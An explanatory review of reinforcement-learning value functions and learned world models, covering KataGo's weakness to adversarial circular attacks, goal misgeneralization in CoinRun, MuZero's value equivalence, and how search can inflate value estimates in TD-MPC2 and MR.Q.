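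For most of a losing game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, too late to save the ring. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program.

More search helped KataGo only a little. The adversary won all 1,000 test games against KataGo without search, and 97 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. The adversary still won 82 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched a million positions per move, and 72 per cent of 50 when it searched ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

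Averaging over many positions works well when the network's errors differ from one position to the next. But until the search reaches the capture, nearly every position it evaluates contains the same misjudged ring. Shared errors did little harm to TD-Gammon's choice of moves, but KataGo can only save the ring if it ranks the rescuing moves above all others, and it gives them no advantage because it already evaluates the ring as safe.

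The fault appears to be in a small part of the network. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, which determined whether the ring was complete. The network's internal numbers were similar up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26. Training on circular positions changed the same channels.

### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08 per cent of its practice games started from positions where the attack was under way. Later versions almost always beat the original adversary, but after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it began winning again.

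Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair in newer versions, along with two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer. New or retrained circular attacks beat all of them:

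| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer-based program | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round version when that version searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. Each repaired program learned to beat the attacks it had trained on but failed against rings of a different size or with different stones inside. People find all these variations about equally easy to handle.

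KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for large groups. The transformer's losses count against this explanation, though Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program faces an opponent with the same weakness, so neither side learns to capture the ring. If so, KataGo's predicted chance of winning may be roughly right in games against itself and wrong only against an opponent who plays differently.

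### What raises and lowers value in CoinRun

Go positions are hard to interpret, so value features are easier to see in a simpler game. In CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level, avoiding enemies, buzzsaws and lava, to reach a coin at the far end, which is the only reward. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained an agent that sees one small image at a time and has no memory.

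The CoinRun agent has no world model. A learned policy chooses its actions, and its value function only helps to train that policy. The CoinRun studies therefore show what a learned value function responds to, but not how an agent should divide the scoring of plans between a value function and a world model.

Since the coin gives a fixed reward, the value is in effect the probability of finishing the level, slightly discounted for delay. Hilton and colleagues measured how much each part of a middle layer contributed to the value by raising all the layer's numbers together from zero to their actual levels and adding up the change in value due to each one. Coins generally raised the value, while enemies and buzzsaws lowered it.

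The measurements also explained sudden errors in the value. Once, the value jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. Another time, it fell from 94 to 85 per cent because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect what the agent did.

To check their interpretation, the researchers edited the network so that later layers no longer received the buzzsaw feature. The share of levels that the agent failed by hitting a buzzsaw rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, and other failures hardly changed. With the network unedited but the buzzsaws made invisible, the share was 32.2 per cent, so the network must have other ways to detect buzzsaws. The test confirms what the feature detects, but does not isolate its role in the value function, because the edited layer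 feeds both the value function and the policy.

Useful features depended on training on varied levels. An agent trained on only 100 levels finished nearly all of them but fewer than two thirds of new ones. Its value estimate rose smoothly during a level, which suggests that it had memorized how many steps remained, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects. With 100,000 training levels, agents finished more than 99 per cent of new levels.

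### When the coin moves

In the standard game, the coin and a long wall both mark the end of every level, so even 100,000 training levels cannot determine how much value the network assigns to each. Hilton and colleagues point out that if reaching the end should raise the value by 2 points, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both versions fit the training levels equally well, but they give different values once the coin is somewhere else.

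*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) tested what agents do in that case. The agents trained on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then played levels with the coin in random places. They still avoided hazards skillfully, but they often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had always been for getting the coin, but in training that had always coincided with reaching the end.

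It is less clear whether the coin had any influence. Langosco and colleagues found that the agents missed it less often than an agent that completely ignored it would. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels, against 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The study suggests that the standard agent may simply have survived longer and run into more coins.

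More varied training largely solves the problem in this game. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) spread the coins over the last fifth of each level during training, and their agent then went for coins anywhere in the level. This worked because the researchers knew they had to separate the coin from the end of the level.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training methods meant to prevent such failures, using a mouse that should find cheese but may instead learn to go to the corner where the cheese usually is. To check whether low scores came from a lack of skill, the researchers also counted how often the mouse reached the corner. Mice that did badly at finding the cheese were still good at reaching the corner.

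These experiments observe the policy, and the value function could have learned something different. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) tests the value function directly by changing one thing in a game state and recording how the estimate responds. After long training, the value of a diamond depended on whether the agent could get it, which usually requires a pickaxe, and the value of food and water depended on how much the agent needed them.

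Because the researchers change the state themselves, this is stronger evidence than a correlation. It also shows that a learned value can depend on a combination of features, such as a diamond together with a pickaxe, and not just on each one separately. Naderi and colleagues call this an implicit world model. But the value function does not predict what state an action would lead to, so an agent would still need a separate model to simulate a plan for getting the pickaxe.

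## MuZero: a world model trained only to predict reward, value and policy

TD-Gammon and AlphaZero could plan because their programmers gave them the rules of the game. Few problems outside board games come with exact rules, so an agent usually has to learn its world model from experience. A model trained to predict the next observation, such as the next frame of a video game, uses much of its capacity on details that do not affect what the agent should do. In 2019 DeepMind introduced MuZero, whose model predicts only reward, value and policy. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports MuZero's results on the three board games and 57 Atari 2600 games.

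### Encoder, dynamics and predictions

Neural networks compute MuZero's three functions:

s⁰ = h(recent observations)

(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

(pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ)

The encoder h turns recent observations into a hidden state s⁰, which is an array of numbers. In Go, the observations are the last eight board positions, and in Atari, they are the last 32 frames and actions. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and outputs a policy p and a value v, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

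The encoder runs once per decision. To simulate three steps, MuZero applies its dynamics function g three times, moving from one hidden state to the next without producing an image of the board or screen. Training doesn't require a hidden state to match the true state of the game or to contain enough information to reconstruct the observation. The hidden state can therefore leave out details that don't affect play, such as clouds drifting across the background of a video game.

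MuZero also searches without the rules of the game. It is given the legal moves in the current position, but not in the positions it simulates. In practice the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games. A simulation can continue past the end of a game, and the network learns to keep predicting the same value from there on.

### How the search scores an action

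The search works like AlphaZero's, except that a simulation's score is the sum of the discounted rewards along the way and the discounted value of the final state. The learned model predicts these rewards and produces the hidden state from which f computes the value. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a simulation goes left and then jumps, with predicted rewards of 0 and 1 and a final value of 6. Its score is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 6 = 5.76. If three earlier simulations that began with left averaged 5, the new average for going left is 5.19.

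The search uses a formula like KataGo's to pick the next action to simulate, adding a policy-based bonus to each action's average value. Atari scores have no fixed range, so MuZero first rescales the averages to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found in the tree so far. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

### The training targets

MuZero learns from recordings of its own games. Training takes a position from a recording, encodes it, and applies the dynamics function five times with the actions that the agent really took. At each of these steps it compares the three predictions with targets from the same moment in the recording:

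| Prediction | Target |
|---|---|
| Reward | The reward the agent received |
| Policy | The share of simulations that the search gave to each action |
| Value in board games | The final result |
| Value in Atari | The next n rewards, plus the search's value estimate for the position n steps later, all discounted |

The hidden states have no training target. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the transition from one hidden state to the next has none either, so training keeps it correct only as far as the value requires, even if it is wrong about what the agent would observe. Training corrects the transition indirectly. If the reward prediction at the third step is wrong, training adjusts the dynamics function at all three steps, and the encoder too, in whatever way reduces the error.

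MuZero plans in advance as well as when it chooses an action, because its search results become training targets. A variant, MuZero Reanalyze, does more of this advance planning by rerunning the search on old recordings with the latest network to get better targets. Trained on 200 million frames per Atari game, it had a median score of 731 per cent of a human tester's, compared with 431 per cent for the best earlier agent trained on that amount.

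MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, without being given the rules. On Atari it beat the previous best agent, which had no world model, in 42 of the 57 games. Longer searches improved play much more in Go than in Atari. MuZero played Go as well with its learned model as AlphaZero did with the exact rules, even when searches were a hundred times longer than those in training. In Atari the scores levelled off at about 100 simulations per move, and the trained policy already played well with effectively no search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model is less accurate in Atari.

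### Value equivalence

Two papers by Christopher Grimm and colleagues explain why a model can ignore so much of the world and still support good plans. Their definition uses the Bellman update, which is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation applied to any function v that gives each state a number:

(T_π v)(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) v(s′)]

Here r and p are a model's rewards and transition probabilities, so each model has its own Bellman operator T_π. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls two models value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same Bellman updates for every policy and function in those sets.

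Suppose an action leads to state s1, with value 0, or to state s2, with value 10, each with probability 0.5. There is no immediate reward and no discount. The action's expected value is therefore 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. A learned model instead predicts with certainty that the action leads to a third state, s3, which has value 5. The action never leads to s3, but a planner that uses these values would still score the action correctly.

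If a change in the rewards makes s2 worth 20, while s1 and s3 keep their values, the action is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 20 = 10, but the model still gives 5. An agent with the true probabilities would only have to correct its value for s2. That correction would have no effect for the agent with the learned model, because s2 does not appear in its simulation.

Changing either part of the agent could fix this error. The value function could raise the value of s3 to 10, or the world model could predict s1 and s2 with the right probabilities. The state s3 has no meaning apart from its value, so it is partly a prediction and partly a valuation. We therefore can't divide MuZero's score exactly between its world model and its value function, even though the program has a separate function for each.

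The model stays correct under some changes in value. Grimm and colleagues prove that a model equivalent for several functions is also equivalent for any weighted sum of them. If every value doubles, so that s2 is worth 20 and s3 is worth 10, the model still gives the correct answer of 10. It fails when the values of s2 and s3 change in different proportions.

Every additional policy or function rules out some models. With ten states, four actions and known rewards, the transition probabilities have 360 free dimensions. Requiring value equivalence for four suitably different policies and five independent functions leaves at most 200, and with ten independent functions only the true model remains. If the agent needs only a few functions, it can choose a simple model from the many that qualify. Grimm and colleagues limited the complexity of the model in small test problems. Training for value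 equivalence gave better policies than training to predict the next state, especially under the tightest limits.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) drops the arbitrary functions and requires only that the model give each policy in the set its correct value function. Even when the set contains every policy, many models meet this requirement, and planning with any of them produces an optimal plan. In one experiment, a model of a small building let the agent move diagonally between squares, which was impossible in the real environment. The model's errors balanced out, so every policy still had its correct value.

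A model is guaranteed to produce an optimal plan only if it gives correct values for all deterministic policies, including ones the agent has never tried. Grimm and colleagues show, under some simplifying assumptions, that reducing MuZero's training loss limits the error only for the policy it currently follows. When they stored MuZero's earlier policies and also trained the model on the values of those policies, the median score over the 57 Atari games rose by a small but significant amount.

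### A new task in the same world

Moerland and colleagues count being able to reuse a world model when the reward changes as one of its main benefits. MuZero's model gives up some of this benefit. If the delivery robot's reward changed to penalize crossing wet floors, a model that predicted camera images would already represent the wet patches. MuZero's hidden states could have left them out, because wet floors had never affected the robot's rewards.

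*Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tests a similar case in small grid worlds. It compares two ways of grouping states, each learned on one task and reused on a second. Groups that predicted the first task's values led to poor results on the second, because the groups depended on the first task's best policy. Groups that predicted rewards often led to the best policy for the second task with little data. MuZero predicts both rewards and values, but it learns only about rewards that occurred in training, so its model may also transfer poorly to a new task, though this experiment did not test MuZero.

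### Chance events and the training loss

In the example, the learned model replaced a chance event with a fixed outcome. MuZero's dynamics function always does this, because it gives one next hidden state for each action. Some later agents use stochastic models, which can assign probabilities to several outcomes. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual MuZero-style loss can train such a model wrongly, even with unlimited data.

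The loss is the squared difference between the value of a state sampled from the model and the value of the state that actually occurred. If the model has the true probabilities for s1 and s2, the sampled state differs from the real one half the time. Each mismatch gives a squared difference of 100, so the average loss is 50. A model that always predicts s3 is off by 5 every time, so its loss is only 25.

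That would be harmless if a state worth exactly 5 were always available. Suppose the nearest is s4, with value 4:

| The model's prediction | Predicted value | Usual loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 or s2, each with probability 0.5 (true) | 5 | 50 | 25 |
| s4 for certain | 4 | 26 | 26 |

The usual loss would select s4 and the wrong value of 4. The true model has a higher loss because the loss includes the variance of the model's predicted values, which is 25 here. Voelcker and colleagues estimate this variance by drawing several states from the model, then subtract it from the loss. The corrected loss is lowest when the average predicted value is right.

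Another fault affects the value function even if the model is perfect. Whichever state the model draws, the world has produced s1 half the time and s2 half the time, so the training target for that state's value averages 5. Training therefore moves both values toward 5, although they should be 0 for s1 and 10 for s2. Subtracting the variance cannot ensure that each state gets the correct value, so Voelcker and colleagues train the values separately with an ordinary TD loss.

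In tests on a thousand small random problems, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values except where the environment was nearly deterministic. It clearly helped a simulated humanoid when the same loss trained both the model and the values, but made less difference for a simulated dog.

The original MuZero escapes both faults because its model is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues also prove that, under some continuity conditions, a deterministic model can give the right expected value one step ahead in a random world. Over two steps, it can still mislead a search. Suppose s1 is worth 0 because going left there earns 0 and going right earns −10, while s2 is worth 10 because going right earns 10 and going left earns 0. An experienced agent sees which state it has reached and goes left in s1 and right in s2, so in its recorded data, going right at this step always earned 10. A deterministic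 model trained on that data would predict a reward of 10 for taking the first action and then going right. A deeper search could therefore raise the first action's score toward 10, although its true value is 5. Schrittwieser and colleagues left random transitions for later work.

### What the learned model contains

Several researchers have examined how close trained models come to value equivalence. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) trained a MuZero agent whose hidden state had only four numbers and plotted the states during training. The states started in almost the same place, but by the end they had spread out and reflected essential parts of how the environment worked, even though the only outside signal was the reward.

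In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how accurate the predicted rewards were. They trained 80 agents on three deterministic tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They added up the model's predicted rewards for a given sequence of actions and compared the sum with the actual total reward from the environment.

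The models were very accurate over one or two steps, but their errors grew with the length of the sequence, even when the actions came from the agent's own policy and the sequence was no longer than those in training. The models therefore weren't fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced their data. Errors were also larger for actions the agent was unlikely to take. In the cart and spacecraft tasks, a model from early in training made large errors when evaluating the better policy the agent followed later. This limits how much an agent can improve by planning, because the search may not identify a better policy when it simulates one.

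To examine MuZero's hidden states, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained it together with a decoder, a network that reconstructs the board or screen from a hidden state. They tested Go on a 9-by-9 board, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games. In the board games, the reconstructed positions followed the real game fairly well even when the model simulated from the first move onward, though stones became blurred after about twenty steps. In Atari, the reconstructed screens stayed close to the real ones for five steps, the length used in training, and then deteriorated. Small moving objects such as the ball blurred or vanished first.

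The decoder's training loss encourages the hidden states to keep visual detail, so an ordinary MuZero agent's hidden states may contain less of it. The loss made little overall difference to how well the agents played. Guei and colleagues also found that planning could make up for many of the model's errors, but very large search trees made play worse. One would expect this if averaging cancels errors that differ between simulations, while deeper simulations bring in larger errors.

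Newer agents can also succeed with an inaccurate model. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) found that two such agents earned high rewards on simple control tasks although they predicted their own hidden states poorly.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* that learning from reward alone works for a standard control problem, in which the state changes linearly with random noise and the cost depends on the squares of the state and the action. Given enough data from a single run, an agent can learn a nearly optimal model and controller by predicting total future costs.

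Tian and colleagues also identify a problem with training on only one step. If the cost of a state depends only on its distance from a target, rotating the hidden state leaves every predicted cost unchanged. The dynamics function might then output a rotated version of the state the encoder would have produced. The next cost would be right, but applying the dynamics function again would start from the wrong coordinates. They recommend training on several steps, as MuZero does, or aligning the coordinates in some other way.

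### Where planning helps

If the model is inaccurate beyond a few steps, it is unclear how much MuZero gains from planning. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated three uses of the search. It supplies training targets, chooses the actions that generate training data, and chooses actions in the final test. They switched these uses on and off in eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified maze game called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9-by-9 Go, and three tasks that involve controlling simulated bodies.

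The weakest version looked only one step ahead to compute its training targets and took its actions directly from the policy. The researchers scaled all results so that a randomly initialized policy scored 0 per cent and full MuZero scored 100 per cent, and took the median over the tasks and ten training runs of each task.

| Use of the full search | Median strength |
|---|---|
| None (one step of lookahead for targets) | 46.7% |
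| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Gathering data only | 66.7% |
| Training targets and gathering data | 90.3% |
| Training targets, gathering data and the final test | 100% |

Planning helped mostly during training, when it improved the stored policy and values. In most tasks, a trained agent that acted directly from its policy did nearly as well as one that searched. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot (a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum), where search at test time helped strongly. Searching two steps deep during training was enough for reasonable results, even in Sokoban and Go.

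The study dates from the early years of such agents. Its main experiments tested agents on the tasks they had trained on, where a good policy has little to gain from planning. The researchers repeated some experiments with a model that also learned to predict observations. This model was slightly more accurate, but the pattern of results stayed the same.

### Why breadth-first search failed

Hamrick and colleagues then gave trained agents a perfect simulator in place of the learned model. With MuZero's normal search, even 625 simulations per move typically improved results by only about 2 percentage points. Scores in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but the simulator contained information the player could not see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

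The agent did much worse with breadth-first search than when it followed its policy without searching. Breadth-first search tries every action from the current state before it looks any deeper, and it ignores the policy's probabilities. Sokoban has five actions, so a search of five steps tries each one once and picks the one that leads to the highest value. The simulator made no errors, so the value function must have caused the drop in performance.

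The value function had learned mostly from states that the agent's policy reaches. Suppose the policy nearly always picks an action whose true value is 0.9, and the value function estimates it correctly. The other four actions have a true value of 0.5, but because the agent has rarely visited the states they lead to, its estimates may be off by 0.5 in either direction. Breadth-first search picks a bad action whenever the estimate for any of the four is more than 0.4 too high. MuZero's normal search rarely uses these unreliable estimates, because the policy gives the four actions a low probability and they therefore get few simulations.

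TD-Gammon also scored every legal move with its value function, and it played very well. Part of the difference is probably due to how the two programs gathered experience. TD-Gammon always played the move it rated highest, so it soon played any move it had overrated, and the results lowered its estimate of that move's value. MuZero's actions also depend on its policy, so it can overrate a move with a low probability for a long time.

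Jinke He and colleagues kept MuZero's learned model but replaced its value function with random rollouts inside the model, so any errors came from the model's predictions. When they also removed the policy's guidance, search failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout, and worked only partly in the cart task. With that guidance, search did better than the policy alone in the cart and spacecraft tasks, though by much less than search with the true dynamics did. The policy therefore affects a plan's score indirectly, by keeping MuZero's search among actions for which both the model and the value function are fairly accurate.

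An unfamiliar environment weakens that protection. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Search with the learned model raised scores very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but scores fell sharply beyond that. Search with the perfect simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes. Even so, their scores levelled off well below those of agents trained directly on the new mazes, and began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

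## Simulated robots: short rollouts with a learned value at the end

A robot has to choose how hard to drive each joint from a continuous range, whereas a game program picks from a list of legal moves. One standard simulated humanoid has 21 such controls and a simulated dog has 38, so no search can try every action. Planners for these bodies sample a few hundred short action sequences and use a learned value function to estimate the reward that comes after each sequence ends. This often works well, but it can also make an agent perform much worse, even when its world model is accurate.

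### How TD-MPC2 chooses an action

TD-MPC2 combines temporal-difference learning with model predictive control, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control. It has five parts (Hansen, Su and Wang, *TD-MPC2*, 2023). An encoder turns the observation into a hidden state z, and a dynamics network predicts the next hidden state after an action. A reward network predicts the reward, a value function estimates Q(z,a), and a policy learns to choose actions with a high Q.

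TD-MPC2 trains its dynamics network to predict the encoder's output for the actual next observation. This gives its hidden states a training target, which MuZero's hidden states lack. Like MuZero, TD-MPC2 never reconstructs the observation itself.

To choose an action, the agent plans as follows, with the settings that Chang and colleagues list:

1. The policy proposes 24 action sequences, each three steps long. The planner draws another 488 at random around a starting guess, which is the previous plan moved forward by one step.
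2. The planner simulates all 512 sequences and gives each the score r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³Q(z₃,a), where a is the action that the policy would take in the final state z₃.
3. It keeps the 64 best sequences and averages them, with more weight on higher scores. A sequence that scores 2 points below the best gets about 37 per cent as much weight. The planner then draws 488 new sequences around this average.
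4. After six rounds, it picks one of the best sequences, carries out the first action, and plans again from the next observation.

The agent therefore simulates nearly 3,000 plans to choose each action. Without the final-state value, a humanoid might throw itself forward to gain speed in the first three steps even if it would fall on the fifth.

Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 tasks, including walking, running and handling objects, using the same settings for all of them. It did better overall than earlier agents with and without world models. They also trained agents of different sizes, each on 80 tasks at once. The average score rose from 16 out of 100 for the agent with 1 million parameters to 71 for the one with 317 million.

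### Dreamer: practising inside the model

The Dreamer agents use a world model almost entirely for background planning. *DiffDreamer* (2026), which applies the method to quadrotor drones, describes how DreamerV3 learns. Starting from a recorded situation, the current policy acts inside the model, which predicts the resulting states and rewards. The value function learns to predict the returns of these imagined rollouts, and the policy learns to increase them. In the real environment, the agent follows its policy without searching.

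Dreamer trains its value function toward a λ-return, which blends estimates from imagined rollouts of different lengths and is similar to TD-MPC2's score for a plan. At λ = 1, it is the discounted sum of all the imagined rewards and the final state's value. At λ = 0, it is one imagined reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Dreamer uses these returns to improve its value function and policy, while TD-MPC2 uses its scores to choose the next action.

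Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) introduced Dreamer 4 in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* and tested it on the video game Minecraft. The agent learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game itself during training. It first learned to predict the video, then to copy the players' actions and predict rewards. Finally, it improved its policy by practising inside the learned world model, which stayed fixed during this stage.

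Mining a diamond takes an experienced person about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. Dreamer 4 uses a discount factor of γ = 0.997, so a reward 50 seconds ahead counts for only about 5 per cent of its amount. The researchers divided the work into 20 tasks, each with its own reward, and a fixed sequence of prompts told the agent which task to pursue. In 1,000 hour-long games, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent. An agent built on a pretrained vision-language model made the pickaxe in 11 per cent of games. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds by learning only from recordings.

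A policy that practises in a model can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Earlier Dreamer agents regularly collected new data in the real environment, which exposed these mistakes. A developer explained on the podcast TalkRL that this is hard to do with a real humanoid robot, because a partly trained policy is not fit to control one. Dreamer 4's training instead penalizes the policy for straying from the actions it learned by copying people. Hafner and colleagues also trained the model on a uniform sample of the recordings, since a sample weighted toward successes could make its predictions too optimistic.

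Other recent work changes how the model learns. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) presents Dreamer-CDP, which, like MuZero, learns without reconstructing images. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines Dreamer agents that keep learning during the test.

### A search that fails with perfect knowledge

Chang and colleagues begin their study of search with an agent that has an exact world model and an exact value function. The agent starts at the beginning of a chain of states. In each state, one of A actions moves it forward, and every other action sends it to a dead end that it can never leave. The only reward is at the end of the chain. States on the chain have a positive value, and the dead end has a value of 0.

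The planner samples m random sequences of n actions and picks the one with the highest score. Only one of the Aⁿ possible sequences stays on the chain. A single sample therefore misses it with probability 1 − 1/Aⁿ, and the probability that at least one of the m samples finds it is

1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ

With 10 actions and 1,000 samples, the chance falls quickly as the planner looks further ahead:

| Steps simulated | Chance of finding a plan with any value |
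|---|---|
| 1 | almost 1 |
| 3 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 |

Drawing new samples around the best ones would not help, because every plan that leaves the chain scores 0. An agent that tried each action for one step and looked up the exact value of the next state would always choose correctly, and simulating further would only make it worse.

TD-MPC2 takes candidate plans from its policy as well as from random sampling, but a long search still needs a policy that is already good. Suppose the policy picks the right action nine times in ten. A ten-step plan from it then stays on the chain with probability 0.35, so at least one of 24 such plans almost certainly does. If the policy is right only half the time, the chance that any of the 24 stays on the chain is about 2 per cent.

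### Adding search to MR.Q

Chang and colleagues then tested search with learned models, using an agent called MR.Q. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) introduced MR.Q to get the benefits of a world model without simulating anything when the agent acts. Its encoder learns to predict rewards and later hidden states, as in TD-MPC2, but MR.Q uses these predictions only to learn good features. It then trains a value function and a policy on those features with ordinary TD updates.

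Fujimoto and colleagues justify this design with a proof about simpler agents whose value function is a weighted sum of fixed features. For these agents, TD learning gives the same values as adding up the future rewards that a linear model of the features predicts. The more accurately the features predict rewards and later features, the smaller the possible error in the values. The proof does not cover MR.Q's nonlinear value function, but it gives a reason to expect that features trained for prediction will also be useful for estimating value. Skipping the search also saves time. On a simulated running task, MR.Q acted about 1,900 times per second, DreamerV3 236 times and TD-MPC2 27 times.

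Chang and colleagues measured the effect of search by adding TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q and removing it from TD-MPC2, which was possible because the two agents are so similar. They tested the agents on two standard collections of simulated bodies, Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite. Gym scores are scaled so that TD3, an older agent, scores 1. DeepMind Control scores are in thousands of points, with a maximum of 1.

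Search cut MR.Q's average score from 1.46 to 0.67 on Gym and from 0.84 to 0.65 on DeepMind Control. In a comparison on 17 tasks, search made MR.Q worse on 16 and TD-MPC2 better on 12. An inaccurate model cannot explain the difference, because MR.Q predicted its own next hidden states more accurately than TD-MPC2 did on 13 of the 17 tasks. Both agents were given the same kind of hidden state to make these errors comparable.

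Of the DeepMind Control tasks, making a humanoid stand up showed the greatest contrast. MR.Q's plan scores, which include the learned value of the plan's final state, differed from the true return up to the end of the attempt by about 4 points, while TD-MPC2's differed by about 41. Yet search lowered MR.Q's result by 757 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 234.

The researchers measured these errors at states that each trained agent reached by itself. A planner also scores thousands of unusual plans, and a few large errors among these can determine which plan it chooses while barely affecting the average error. The result therefore shows that average accuracy is a poor guide to whether search will help. Similarly, in *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), sixteen times as much training data cut a world model's prediction error to less than a third, but the planner using the model earned about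 the same reward.

### Why search inflated the values

Chang and colleagues trace the damage to a mismatch in how the agent learns its values. After taking action a in state s, the agent moves Q(s,a) toward

r + γQ(s′,π(s′))

where π(s′) is the action that the stored policy would take next. In ordinary MR.Q, the policy also controls the body, so the agent tries the overrated actions that the policy picks and corrects their values, as TD-Gammon did. With search, the planner controls the body instead, so the agent may never try the policy's action.

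Suppose the policy's next action has a stored value of 60 but is really worth 40. The planner simulates it, finds a better action worth 50 and takes that one, but the update for the previous state still uses 60. Because the agent doesn't take the overrated action, the action's real result never corrects this number, and later updates carry the error back to earlier states. Running a search for every training example would avoid the mismatch, but it would be far too slow because each update uses 256 examples.

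Choosing the plan with the highest score also tends to select a plan whose score is too high. Suppose all plans are really worth 50 and the errors in their scores are independent, with a standard deviation of 5. On average, the best score will be about 58 among 10 plans and about 65 among 500, even though the chosen plan is still worth only 50.

To measure overestimation, the researchers returned the simulator to states that the trained agent had visited, let the agent continue from each one 100 times, and compared the average return with the agent's estimate. Adding search made MR.Q overestimate its returns in nearly every task. It overestimated least on the one task where search helped. TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, but its estimates were much too high on the five tasks where search had made it perform worse. This is only a correlation, so the researchers also tested whether reducing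 the overestimation would make search useful.

### The lowest of ten estimates

The modified agent, MRS.Q, has ten value functions and always uses the lowest of their estimates. The estimates tend to be close together for familiar actions and spread out for unfamiliar ones, so using the minimum penalizes unfamiliar plans. For example, suppose three value functions give estimates of 49, 50 and 51 for a familiar plan and 30, 55 and 80 for an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar plan has the higher average, 55 against 50, but the familiar plan scores higher because its lowest estimate is 49 rather than 30.

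MRS.Q uses the minimum of its value estimates both in its training targets and when it scores the final state of a plan. TD-MPC2 has five value functions and picks two at random, using their minimum for training and their average for planning. Chang and colleagues also removed the random noise that MR.Q adds to its actions and made some smaller changes to the model's training.

Another remedy is to train the stored policy to imitate the planner, so that both choose similar actions. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) adds a constraint that does this to TD-MPC2, and the BMPC agent uses a related method. The results below include HumanoidBench, a harder set of tasks for a humanoid with or without movable hands, also scored in thousands of points.

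| Agent | Gym | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no search | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-M(PC)² | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| BMPC | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

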